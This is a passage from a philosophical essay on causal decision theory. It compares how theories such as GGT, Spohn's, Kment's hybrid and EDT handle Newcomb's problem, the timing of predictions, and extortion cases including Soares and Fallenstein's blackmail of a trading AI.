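The derivative is the rate at which ex ante expected utility changes as the policy shifts towards a. An ex ante optimal policy must meet this condition, because otherwise a small shift would improve it. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore compatible with CDT under GGT. The proof generalises the examples, in which an act's causal advantage is the corresponding ex ante rate of change divided by a positive number.

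### Policies that are compatible but not optimal

The converse of the theorem's corollary is false, because the condition is only first-order: it rules out improvement by small shifts in the policy but not by large ones. In the first version of the twins' dilemma, Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is

V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante expected utility | Slope of V | Compatible with CDT under GGT? |
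|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −2 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | −2 | No |

The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is the worst policy, but it is compatible because cooperating and defecting tie at that probability. Always defecting is also compatible, because if Dorothea were slightly more likely to cooperate, she would lose more than she would gain from the effect on Theodora.

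The kind of deliberation Joyce describes would exclude the worst policy. If Dorothea is slightly more than 36% likely to cooperate, cooperating looks better and she becomes more inclined to do it, whereas defecting looks better if she is slightly less likely to cooperate. But if she starts below 36%, she will end up always defecting, which is still worse than the best policy. GGT therefore permits causal agents to follow the ex ante optimal policy but does not always require it.

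This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The slope is then the same for every p, and one-boxing is the only compatible policy.

### Discontinuous dependence

Some predictors react abruptly to a tiny change in the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that if such predictors are allowed, no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest requirements can always make the ex ante optimal policy compatible with CDT.

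If a problem contains an exact copy of the agent that has a positive probability of existing, a faithful theory gives the agent some credence in being that copy and treats choosing an act as making the copy more likely to perform it. A fanciful theory sometimes gives positive credence to a state that has no chance of occurring under the agent's policy. The theorem covers every theory that is faithful and not fanciful, including GGT.

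The proof uses an example in which a demon poisons a bottle of wine if he predicts that the agent will drink it with any positive probability. Drinking is worth 1 if the wine is safe and −100 if it is poisoned, and not drinking is worth 0. The ex ante optimal policy is never to drink.

Suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. If the agent is the demon's prediction, its act makes no difference, since the real agent won't drink anyway. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, because a theory that is not fanciful assigns zero credence to the wine being poisoned under this policy. A faithful theory assigns some credence to the agent being real, so drinking looks better than abstaining. The optimal policy is therefore incompatible with CDT.

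The demon in this example is unusually powerful because he can tell a probability of zero from a very small one, which is impossible with any fixed number of simulations. Suppose he instead simulates the agent once and poisons the wine only if the simulated agent drinks. Drinking with probability p is worth p − 101p², so the best policy is to drink with probability 1/202. With more simulations, the best probability gets closer to zero but never reaches it, and GGT still applies. The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for agents whose predictors can read their exact probabilities.

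The positive results also require the dependants to randomise independently. Suppose the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor puts $3 in the box that a simulation of the agent leaves behind, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If the simulation's random choices always match the agent's, any box the agent takes will be empty, so the ex ante optimal policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither believes that each box has a 50% chance of containing $3. It therefore expects taking a box to gain it 50 cents if it is real and to make no difference if it is simulated, so CDT does not support the optimal policy.

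### Predictions that involve no simulation

Even when the predictor runs no simulation, GGT requires the agent to give some credence to being the prediction. In support, Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on that thing's functional or behavioural properties. If so, an agent that believes a prediction will match its act exactly should treat the prediction as it would treat an exact copy of itself.

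This stretches functionalism a long way. A prediction could be a tick on a form, which matches the agent's act but has none of the memories, beliefs or reasoning that lead functionalists to regard a simulation as a mind. An agent that is reading the rules and weighing its options has excellent evidence that it is not such a prediction.

Aaronson's claim about "you-complete" predictions would help here, since it implies that any reliable predictor has to reproduce the whole person. But a commenter on his post objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether people knew it and accepted it. Aaronson replied that the predictor must be able to predict anything to which the choice might be sensitive, but the choice of someone who settled on an answer years ago may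 be sensitive to little.

Neal puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks accurate prediction is possible without simulation or backward causation. This is reasonable if the predictor is almost never wrong. But one-boxing is ex ante optimal even against a predictor who does only slightly better than chance, and a questionnaire about philosophical opinions might well be that accurate.

Twins who wear shoes of different colours raise another difficulty. If Dorothea sees that her shoes are red and knows that Theodora's are blue, she would ordinarily be certain that she is not Theodora, and under CDT she should then defect. To make cooperation compatible with CDT, Cooper and colleagues allow agents to give credence to being in positions where they would see something different from what they actually see. Such a credence is hard to regard as an ordinary belief about who one is.

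GGT also doesn't determine how confident the agent should be that it is the prediction. For the 75% accurate predictor, we could give the prediction a weight of 2 instead of 1. The agent would then be 2/3 confident that it was the prediction, but if it was, one-boxing would raise the probability of a full box by only 25 percentage points instead of 50. The causal advantage of one-boxing would be about $166,333 instead of $249,500. The agent one-boxes either way, and no fact about its situation determines whether 1/2 or 2/3 is correct. If the simulations were real, their expected number would determine the credence.

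The formal definition of a dependant does not specify how the dependence arises, so it can include a prediction based on the agent's genes, and even the gene in Spohn's smoking example if the agent's policy is evidence about it. An agent that applied GGT to that example would give some credence to being the gene and might refuse to smoke, which is the kind of advice causal theorists reject in EDT.

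A defender of GGT might reply that its good results are reason enough to adopt these beliefs. Some people argue from results in a similar way when they reject EDT or certain theories of self-locating belief because the two together can lead an agent to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses this argument and defends the combination. If results do count, GGT has the advantage of supporting the ex ante optimal policy. But a theorist who adopts GGT for that reason has already accepted that policy as the standard of rational choice, so the beliefs provide no independent causal argument for one-boxing.

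The original simulation argument is stronger when the agent doesn't know how the predictor works. Let s be the probability that the predictor fills the box according to what a conscious simulation of the agent does. For a thirder who cares about the real agent's winnings, the causal advantage of one-boxing is proportional to 1,000,000s − 1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever s is above 0.1%. An agent that is sure the predictor used only a questionnaire has no such reason to one-box.

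## Which versions reach predictions made before the commitment

Predictions based on questionnaires, simulations or DNA samples might all be accurate, but the causal theories treat them differently, depending on what each theory places before the prediction.

### A test for relabelling

Most causal arguments for one-boxing place some commitment of the agent's before the prediction. This may be an early decision, a plan the agent would have adopted, or the deliberation of a simulated copy. An ordinary causal agent would also one-box if it had bound itself that early. We can therefore compare a theory's verdicts with the choices of an ordinary causal agent bound on the date the theory assigns to the commitment. If they match for every record, the theory gives binding an earlier date but otherwise leaves the cutoff unchanged. A theory escapes the cutoff if it recommends one-boxing even when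 no decision, binding or simulated deliberation of the agent causally preceded the record.

The binding date must fall within the agent's life. Otherwise even unconditional one-boxing would count as relabelling, because a causal agent bound at the beginning of the universe would also one-box.

Suppose again that the agent can bind itself on Wednesday and chooses on Friday, and that the predictor is 99% accurate. The agent knows which of these records she used:

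- **(a)** an observation from Thursday, after the binding;
- **(b)** an observation of the agent's settled character from Tuesday, before it had heard of the boxes;
- **(c)** a copy of its genes or original code, which she read before it had ever deliberated;
- **(d)** a simulation that starts from a copy of the agent's state on Tuesday and runs its deliberation forward.

The table shows what an agent following each theory does on Friday. It includes Boris Kment's hybrid of CDT and EDT, which we discuss after the other theories.

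| Theory | (a) After binding | (b) Settled character | (c) Genes or original code | (d) Simulation | Effect on the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT, regret within states, benchmark theory, graded ratifiability, deliberational CDT, causal evaluation of plans | One box | Both | Both | Both, if sure it is real | None |
| Reflexive decision models | One box | One box, if character includes a decision | Both | As in (b) | Relabels |
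| Cohesive decision theory, causal version | One box | One box, if we imagine an earlier commitment | Both | As in (b) | Relabels |
| Disposition-based theories, read causally | One box | One box, if we assess lifelong dispositions | Both | As in (b) | Relabels |
| Simulation argument | One box | Both | Both | One box | Relabels |
| Kment's hybrid theory | One box | Depends on belief in determinism | Depends on belief in determinism | Depends on belief in determinism | Can escape |
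| Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT) | One box | One box | One box | One box | Escapes |
| Epistemic contours, with a perfect predictor | One box | One box | One box | One box | Escapes |
| Dependency equilibria, without a causal explanation | One box | One box | One box | One box | Escapes |
| EDT, evidential cohesive theory, regret about type weighted by evidence | One box | One box | One box | One box | Escapes |

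Record (a), made on Thursday, is a control. Binding on Wednesday influences it, so every theory can recommend binding, and the agent then stays bound through Friday.

### Settled character

The theories in the top row differ in how they handle the psychopath button and sequences of bets, but they give the same result for record (b). Each holds the contents of the opaque box fixed when comparing one-boxing with two-boxing, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Arntzenius's and Joyce's models of deliberation also lead to two-boxing, as do Armendt's advice about stopping early and Bales's theory of intentions.

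Spohn gets a different verdict by treating the agent's settled character as an early decision. He adds that the predictor could tell real commitment from the appearance of it. Suppose the character formed at 20. An ordinary causal agent that bound itself at 20 would also take one box if the predictor's record was made after that, and both boxes if it was made before. Spohn's theory therefore only renames the commitment, and even that requires a settled character to include a decision about boxes the agent has never heard of. If it doesn't, Spohn's method places the character causally before the decision, and the agent should take both boxes.

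The causal version of Meacham's cohesive theory also recommends one-boxing here only if we imagine that the agent committed earlier, and we then have to say when. Gauthier's and Fisher's theories likewise require us to say when the agent acquired its disposition.

Greene's (2018) *Success-First Decision Theories* makes the choice between one-boxing and two-boxing depend on whether we treat acts or decision theories as the independent variable. If we vary the decision theory, the result also depends on when we vary it. If an experimenter randomly assigns theories to people before the predictor observes them, the one-boxers will average $979,000 more. If she assigns them afterwards, the two groups will find full boxes equally often, and the two-boxers will average $1,000 more. In the second case, the predictor will be much less accurate, because the random assignment breaks the connection between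 the predictor's evidence and people's choices.

### Genes and original code

Record (c) clearly predates any commitment, because a baby has decided nothing when somebody reads its DNA. Any later commitment comes too late to affect the prediction. An appendix to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is based on the agent's genes, and perhaps on the state of the universe at its birth. A causal agent that plans ahead at any time after its birth will still plan to take both boxes.

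Cooper and colleagues note that one could in principle adopt a standpoint before birth and imagine the agent choosing its own genes. From there, causal reasoning favours one-boxing genes. They also observe that their ex ante standard, which always favours one-boxing here, is equivalent to a causal standard assessed from a point early enough for all the dependence to be causal. Nobody occupies that point in the case of genes, but a designer still writing a program's original code does, and has an excellent causal reason to make the program one-box. The finished program doesn't have this reason, because its code has already been copied by the time it first deliberates, and it can gain $1,000 by taking both boxes.

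This verdict follows from Spohn's own graphs. The genes correspond to the earlier factor in the graph he takes from Eells, where he accepts two-boxing. He might argue that original code is different because a program's rationality is present in its code from the start. Poellinger's broad reading of the decision node, which includes rational principles, would help this argument. But code that has never run has not reached a decision. If he counted it as a decision anyway, it would be hard to explain why genes that reliably produce one-boxers are not decisions too.

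Cohesive decision theory also has to keep the genes fixed when it evaluates strategies causally, because the agent would have had the same DNA if it had followed a different strategy on Friday. The genes also stay fixed if we ask how this person would have done with a different disposition. People with one-boxing dispositions are far richer than people without them, but comparing those two groups is evidential.

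Four of the theories in the table always one-box here, and each relies on a connection other than ordinary causal influence. In GGT, the agent gives some credence to being the prediction, even if the prediction is only a note in a laboratory file. With equal weights on the agent and the prediction, one-boxing has a causal advantage of $489,500.

Poellinger's contour links the act directly to the prediction, and dependency equilibria evaluate the agent's act by evidential standards. If we add Spohn's causal explanation in terms of entangled decisions, the agent two-boxes again, because the predictor's reading of DNA does not count as an entangled decision. Price and Liu regard one-boxing as a cause of the earlier prediction, so they could recommend one-boxing here too.

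Even EDT's result is less certain here than the table suggests, because Eells's argument for two-boxing applies if the agent is fully aware of the motives through which its genes affect the act. The table is based on the assumption that some of the correlation remains after the agent introspects.

### A modification that the simulation lacked

The simulation argument fits the test for relabelling, because the relevant commitment is the one the simulated agent makes before the forecast. It doesn't help when the prediction is based on a character assessment or a DNA sample.

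Spohn does not automatically count a simulation as an early decision by the real agent. He requires the variables in a causal graph to be specific, located at a particular time and usually in a particular person, so the simulated agent's decision and the real agent's are two nodes, with the Tuesday state as their common cause. His method recommends two-boxing unless that state already contained a decision or the agent doubts that it is the real agent. Cohesive decision theory can recommend one-boxing for another reason. If the simulated choice counts as one of the agent's own decision problems, a strategy covers both that choice and the real one.

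Suppose the simulation started from Tuesday's state, and the agent adopts a new decision rule on Wednesday and remembers doing so. Whether this memory proves that the agent is real depends on what the predictor simulated.

If the simulation includes all of Wednesday, the simulated agent also adopts the new rule and remembers it, so having that memory doesn't show that an agent is real. The agent already couldn't be sure on Wednesday that it was real, so it had a causal reason to bind itself then, even though the predictor had copied it on Tuesday.

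If the simulation jumps from Tuesday straight to the boxes, an agent that remembers Wednesday knows it is real and gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Between these extremes, let m be the probability that the simulated agent has the same memory. A thirder who expects exactly one simulation is then m/(1 + m) confident of being simulated. One-boxing is better if

1,000,000m > 1,000

so the memory must be very strong evidence of being real before it favours two-boxing. If there is even a 1% chance that the simulation contains it, the agent should one-box, provided it cares about the real agent's winnings.

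The predictor's stipulated 99% accuracy also limits how much the simulation can leave out. If the new rule changes what the agent does on Friday, a simulation without the rule will get the choice wrong. If the simulated agent one-boxes but the real one uses its memory to justify two-boxing, the prediction is also wrong. So the simulation must include anything that would change the choice, or the predictor must correct for what the simulation omits.

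GGT handles these possibilities with Cooper and colleagues' extension for agents who can make different observations. The agent has a separate policy for each observation, and GGT evaluates each policy while holding the others fixed. The memory of Wednesday counts as an observation. If the forecast varies with what the agent would do given that memory, shifting the policy for that memory from two-boxing to one-boxing raises the agent's expected payoff at a rate of $979,000. If the forecast depends only on what an unmodified agent would do, the shift lowers the expected payoff at a rate of $1,000. In the first case, GGT recommends one-boxing even if no simulated agent has the memory. An ordinary argument from uncertainty about being simulated could not support one-boxing under that condition.

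### Kment's theory and acts that the past determines

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, offers a way to one-box against genes that doesn't require the agent to suspect it is a prediction. His starting point is a bet that Ahmed devised as a counterexample to CDT. You are certain that determinism is true, and you can raise your arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, necessitates that you keep it down:

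| | They necessitate keeping it down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You can't influence the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability p that you were determined to keep your arm down when it evaluates either act. The expected value of raising your arm is 11p − 1 and that of keeping it down is 11p − 10, so CDT recommends raising it. But you lose $1 if you raise it, since you were then not determined to keep it down, and you gain $1 if you keep it down. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down.

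Kment argues that CDT counts the wrong possibilities when evaluating an act. For raising your arm, it includes a case in which the past and the laws rule out your raising it and you raise it anyway. In his view, a rational agent must hold fixed all the facts its decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and it is wishful thinking to consider what would happen if they were different. The agent should therefore evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts leave the act possible.

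Let ◇A be the claim that the facts beyond the agent's influence are compatible with act A, and let D be the claim that those facts settle whether the agent does A. Kment's value for A is then

K(A) = P(D | ◇A) V(A | D) + P(not D | ◇A) U(A | not D)

As before, V is evidential value and U is causal value. An agent certain that its act is predetermined follows EDT, and one certain that it isn't follows CDT. An agent that is unsure uses a weighted average of V and U.

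Suppose an undecided agent thinks that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If it is certain that nothing beyond its influence settles its choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If it is certain that its choice is already settled, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. For intermediate cases, let t be its credence that the choice is settled. Since it regards the two choices as equally likely, learning that one-boxing is possible lowers this credence to t/(2 − t), and learning that two-boxing is possible does the same. Assuming the predictor is equally accurate either way, the advantage of one-boxing is

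980,000 × t/(2 − t) − 1,000

This is positive if t is above about 0.2%. An agent that takes determinism at all seriously should therefore one-box, whether the predictor read its genes, observed its character or simulated it. The agent doesn't need to have made any decision before the record, so Kment's theory can avoid the cutoff.

It does so by giving weight to a non-causal dependence. The agent has no more influence over its DNA than before, but if the past settles its choice, a past in which it one-boxes usually also contains a prediction that it will. A causal theorist will object that two-boxing still pays $1,000 more whatever is in the box. Kment replies that the same dominance argument also supports raising your arm in Ahmed's bet. He accepts the argument only when the probabilities of the states remain the same on the assumption that each act is possible. They do not remain the same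 when the agent thinks its choice may be settled.

Joyce has defended the causal verdict on a variant of Ahmed's bet. He argues that you aren't really facing a choice if the past settles what you will do, so you should deliberate only on the assumption that it doesn't. This would restore two-boxing when the prediction is based on genes. Kment answers with a choice between two bets. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and gains $1 if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, it seems you should bet on indeterminism even if you are almost certain that determinism is true. This is a serious difficulty for Joyce's argument, although one could accept Kment's criticism without accepting his theory.

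Kment's theory also has awkward consequences. If an agent is certain that the past gives its choice a 99.99% chance but doesn't settle it, then by Kment's formula it should two-box. If it then becomes certain that the chance is 100%, the value of two-boxing drops from $501,000 to $11,000. Kment replies that the agent's relevant credences change just as abruptly. Once the agent is certain that the past settles its choice, assuming that one-boxing is possible amounts to assuming that it will one-box, which is strong evidence about the box. This explains the drop, but it is still surprising that such a small chance of choosing otherwise matters so much when the predictor is equally accurate in both cases.

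The weight on evidence also depends on what the agent believes about determinism, not on how the predictor works. A convinced determinist will therefore follow EDT in medical cases too. If petting a healthy cat is evidence of carrying the parasite, the determinist shouldn't pet it. Kment's theory therefore won't give a causal theorist both one-boxing and the usual causal advice about cats and smoking genes. Still, the theory has a motivation independent of Newcomb's problem, so it is more than a way to justify one-boxing.

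### When the date is unknown

So far, the agent has known which record the predictor used, but in practice it may have little idea. If on Wednesday it must adopt a rule for Friday and doesn't expect to learn the record's date, it is in the same position as the agent that could not write an exception for early records. It should then commit to one-boxing if the probability w that the predictor uses a record made after the binding is above about 0.1%.

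More generally, if the opaque box may contain M, the transparent box contains k, and the predictor has accuracy α, the threshold is

w = k / [(2α − 1)M]

With $1,000 in the transparent box, this gives:

| Prize in the opaque box | Predictor's accuracy | Required probability of a later record |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| $1,000,000 | 51% | 5% |
| $10,000 | 99% | 10.2% |
| $2,500 | 99% | 40.8% |

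With the familiar payoffs, the threshold is tiny because the prize is a thousand times the sum the agent gives up. But with a $2,500 prize, a causal agent needs substantial evidence that the predictor will look again.

Under the familiar payoffs, uncertainty about the prediction's date makes the cutoff less important. Predictors often combine old and new evidence, and few agents could be 99.9% sure that nobody has updated a file. A causal agent that binds itself on Wednesday will therefore one-box in many cases where the record turns out to date from Tuesday, because it cannot tell these cases from the ones its binding influences. It will usually find the million in them.

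Better information restores the separation. If w is 1/2, the agent should be willing on Wednesday to pay up to $500 for a reliable way to learn the date before Friday, so that it can take both boxes against old records. Against Tuesday records, agents who buy this information usually end up much poorer than those who stay ignorant and one-box, but the causal agent regards this difference as only a correlation.

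The threshold also applies only if the agent commits before the later possible date of the record. Suppose the agent reaches Friday without committing and doesn't know whether the record dates from Tuesday or Thursday. Both days are now in the past, so taking both boxes gains $1,000 in either case, even if the probability of a Thursday record is 99%.

### When an earlier date is a real gain

A defender of the theories that relabel the commitment can reply that moving the date earlier is valuable in itself. If a predictor examined two agents on Tuesday, one who had been committed since Monday and one who first thought about predictors on Wednesday, the committed agent can expect $979,000 more. A theory that helps people commit sooner would therefore benefit them greatly.

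A commitment helps if it existed before the predictor made its record and could influence that record. Someone who adopts a theory on Wednesday and concludes that a rational person would have been committed since Monday doesn't get this benefit. The predictor's record shows what they were like on Tuesday, and giving up $1,000 on Friday won't change it. Being committed on Wednesday does help if other predictors examine them later, but an ordinary binding made that day would help just as much.

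Ordinary CDT recommends early binding too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests thinking through hypothetical cases before they arise and working out now which commitments one would like to have. A causal agent should agree if it expects enough predictors to make the effort worthwhile. It should prefer a general commitment to a series of separate ones, since it may not hear about a particular prediction until the predictor has already examined it. For an agent that expects only one Newcomb prediction, a general commitment that costs $5,000 in effort is worth making today if doing so raises the probability of being committed in time by more than about 0.5 percentage points.

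Spohn could claim a further advantage if being rational were enough to make someone committed. People would then need neither outside enforcement nor advance planning, and the commitment would cover problems they had never imagined. This would help anyone who had become committed in this way before a predictor observed them, but it would come too late to affect a prediction based on their DNA.

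## Which versions resist extortion

Commitments also matter when a predictor is choosing whom to threaten. Suppose a threatener can demand 10 from an agent and threaten to inflict a loss of 100 if the agent refuses. The threatener loses 5 if it carries out the threat. It makes the demand only if it predicts that the agent will pay. We assume at first that it always predicts correctly and always carries out its threat if the agent refuses. None of the causal theorists discussed so far analyses exactly this case, so the verdicts and figures below are our own calculations from their theories, except where we attribute them to someone.

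### Paying once the demand has arrived

An ordinary causal agent that has received the demand compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100, and pays. The threatener has already made its forecast and its demand, and the agent can't undo either. The threatener makes the demand because it foresees that the agent will pay. An agent that was certain to refuse would never receive the demand and would lose nothing.

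An agent can prevent the demand by binding itself early enough to refuse. If the threatener will examine the agent on Thursday, the agent can bind itself on Wednesday and avoid losing 10. Binding is riskier here than in Newcomb's problem because the threatener may mistakenly threaten an agent that will not give in. With a 99% accurate threatener, the bound agent expects to lose 1 and the unbound agent 9.9. Binding is worthwhile only if the accuracy is above 10/11, or about 91%, whereas 50.05% was enough in Newcomb's problem.

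If the record dates from Tuesday, binding on Wednesday cannot prevent the demand. It leaves the agent 90 worse off if the demand comes and no worse off if it does not. Uncertainty about the date is also less of a reason to bind than in Newcomb's problem, where a 0.1% chance of a later record was enough. Here, an agent that is sure an old record would lead to a demand should bind itself only if the chance of a later record is above 90%.

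### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe two extortion problems with larger sums. In the first, counterfactual blackmail, an AI researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy artificial agent that trades stocks. The researcher can predict perfectly what the agent will do, and has a virus that, once released, will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent sends the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is risk-averse and releases the virus only if confident of being paid. A causal agent pays once the virus is out, but before the researcher obtained its code, it would have chosen to bind itself to refuse.

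The second problem, retro blackmail, removes this way out. The researcher has the agent's original code, from before the agent deliberated, and the agent knows this. The agent can modify itself after the researcher acquires the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher accounts for this opportunity by working out how an agent with the original code would use it.

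For the causal agent, the researcher's forecast concerns a separate copy, whose choice it cannot influence. Its payoffs in millions of dollars are:

| | The copy makes itself refuse, so no virus | The copy leaves itself unmodified, so the virus comes |
|---|---|---|
| Modify itself to refuse | 0 | −150 |
| Stay unmodified and pay if threatened | 0 | −100 |

Modifying itself gains the agent nothing in the first column and costs it $50 million in the second. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that its copy will stay unmodified would pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification. It would refuse even before the researcher obtained the code, because the code will reflect the agent as it was first written, no matter when it is stolen.

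Soares and Fallenstein want a theory on which the agent reasons that its copy will reach the same conclusion, and that modifying itself will therefore ensure that the researcher never releases the virus. They think this requires two changes to CDT. The first is to have the agent choose a policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation, without first taking account of what it has observed. Theories that do this are called updateless. An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail but still pays in retro blackmail.

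The second change is to evaluate what would happen if the agent's decision algorithm gave a different output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to Spohn, but admit that nobody has formalised it satisfactorily. Their reading of Spohn is generous, because his graphs contain decisions made at particular times.

### Two obstacles to refusing

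The two changes address two separate obstacles. The agent can't influence an old record, and once it has seen the demand, it knows that the threatener hasn't left it alone. Most of the causal theories remove neither obstacle.

Once the demand has arrived, refusing brings a regret of 90 and paying brings none. Benchmark theory compares each payoff with the average of the two, −55, so paying scores +45 and refusing −45. Regret about a missed binding or about the agent's type does not change which act is better.

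Joyce's model of deliberation leads to the same result. Paying is better by 90 whatever probability the agent assigns to paying, so that probability rises to 1.

Deliberation can make a difference before the demand arrives. Suppose that on Wednesday the threatener is equally likely to use a record from Tuesday or Thursday, and that the agent's probability of binding itself is b. Binding gains 10 if the record dates from Thursday. If it dates from Tuesday, the agent thinks there is a probability of 1 − b that the threatener expects payment, in which case binding costs 90. The advantage of binding is therefore

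0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90(1 − b) = 45b − 40

The advantage is positive if b is above 8/9. An agent that starts out nearly certain that it will bind itself becomes more certain as it deliberates, and an agent with more doubt ends up unbound. If the record definitely dates from Tuesday, the advantage is −90(1 − b), which is zero if the agent is already certain that it will bind itself and negative otherwise.

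Spohn's agent refuses only if it had already decided to refuse when the threatener took its record. If it first considers the matter when the demand arrives, it is deciding late and should pay. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reads Spohn as recommending that we all bind ourselves in advance to one-box, even if we don't know that we will ever face the boxes. Schwarz adds that a bound agent doesn't decide to one-box when the time comes, because it is only executing a plan. Likewise, a rational agent might end up refusing a threat even if it could not rationally choose to refuse at the time.

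Meacham's cohesive theory removes the second obstacle because it evaluates strategies from the agent's initial credences. But in the causal version, the first obstacle remains unless we imagine an earlier commitment. If the initial probability of a demand is t whatever the strategy, a strategy of refusing is 90t worse than one of paying. Here too, whether Gauthier's and Fisher's theories recommend refusing depends on the date from which we assess the agent's disposition.

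An agent that follows EDT will bind itself on Wednesday, before any demand has arrived, even against a Tuesday record, because binding is evidence that the threatener has predicted refusal. Once it has seen the demand, it knows that refusing means losing 100, so it pays. The cutoff for an evidential agent is therefore the arrival of the demand, rather than the date of the record as it is for a causal agent. An agent that follows Kment's theory also pays once the demand has arrived, however confident it is of determinism. Poellinger's contours do not help either. The demand that the agent responds to depends on the prediction, so the contour fails his test, as it does in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

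An evidential agent is also open to a form of extortion that fails against a causal one. In Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem, the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is happening sends a message asking for $100 million if either of two conditions holds:

- there is no scandal and the agent will pay;
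- there is a scandal and the agent won't pay.

The message describes this procedure. Given the message, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal. We calculate that agents who would pay lose an average of $100.2 million, and agents who would refuse lose $0.6 million. A convinced determinist who follows Kment's theory would also pay the $100 million.

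### The threat as a game

If the agent chooses in advance how it would respond to a demand, and the threatener chooses whether to make one, the case becomes a game. In each pair of payoffs, the agent's comes first:

| | Threatener demands | Threatener does not demand |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays if asked | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Agent refuses if asked | −100, −5 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In "demand, pay", the agent would lose another 90 by refusing, and the threatener would lose its 10 by staying silent. In "no demand, refuse", the threatener would lose 5 by making the demand, and the agent would gain nothing by switching to paying, because there is no demand. However, the second equilibrium relies on a refusal that a causal agent would not carry out if the demand came.

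Both are also dependency equilibria, in which each act that a player uses has the highest expected utility conditional on that act. For "demand, pay", let d be the limiting probability that the threatener makes the demand if the agent refuses. Paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth −100d, so d must be at least 0.1. The threatener gets 10 by demanding and nothing otherwise. For "no demand, refuse", let q be the limiting probability that the agent pays if the threatener makes the demand. The demand is then worth

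10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5

This is no better than staying silent if q is at most 1/3. The agent loses nothing by refusing, and no act could give it a better outcome. If the players' lapses are independent, d is close to 1 and q is close to 0, so both conditions hold.

These results use Spohn's definition. Portakal and Windisch's stricter definition excludes "demand, pay", because the threatener always gets 0 from staying silent, which cannot match the 10 it gets from the demand. But excluding "demand, pay" gives the agent no reason to refuse.

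"No demand, pay" is also a dependency equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. The threatener leaves a willing payer alone because it believes the agent would probably refuse a demand. Other equilibria are wasteful. Suppose the threatener makes a demand with probability 3/21, and the agent pays in 1/21 of all cases and refuses in 2/21. In the remaining cases, the threatener makes no demand, but the agent would refuse one. The agent then expects to lose 10 whether it pays or refuses, and the threatener expects to gain nothing whether or not it makes a demand.

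A rule that rejects any equilibrium where someone could do better without anyone doing worse excludes the wasteful equilibrium. It doesn't decide between "demand, pay" and "no demand, refuse", since the threatener is better off in the first and the agent in the second. An agent that has already received the demand can't choose between them either, because the agent in the refusing equilibrium expects not to receive one.

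### When the agent may be a simulation

An agent that might be the threatener's simulation has a causal reason to refuse even when it seems to have received a demand. Suppose the threatener simulates the agent's response once, and makes the real demand only if the simulated agent pays. Suppose also that the simulated agent wants to spare the real one. If the agent pays with probability p, the real demand comes with probability p, and the agent's ex ante expected utility is

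V(p) = p[−10p − 100(1 − p)] = 90p² − 100p

The slope of V is 180p − 100. By the condition in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, three policies are compatible with CDT:

| Probability of paying | Expected utility | Slope of V | Why it is compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 | Paying slightly more often would make things worse |
| 5/9 | −27.8 | 0 | Paying and refusing are equally good |
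| 1 | −10 | 80 | Refusing slightly more often would make things worse |

Always refusing and always paying are both local maxima, and the theory permits either. The worst policy lies between them. An agent that expects to refuse never receives a real demand, so if it seems to have received one, it concludes that it must be the simulation. It then refuses, because paying in the simulation would bring about a real demand, which the real agent would refuse and so lose 100.

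An agent that expects to pay thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it pays, the real agent loses 10 in either case. If it refuses, the real agent loses nothing when the refusal is simulated and 100 when it is real. The expected loss from refusing is therefore 50, so the agent pays. It would do better if both its real and simulated selves refused, but each can change only its own act. Halfers and thirders agree about these two policies because, for each policy, both assign the same probability to being the simulation.

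As in the twins' dilemma, the theory permits the best policy without requiring it. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows, for a related class of problems, that such a local condition is necessary but not sufficient for the best policy. UDT is updateless decision theory, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding. Joyce's kind of deliberation would rule out the middle policy, but an agent whose initial inclination to pay was above 5/9 would still end up paying.

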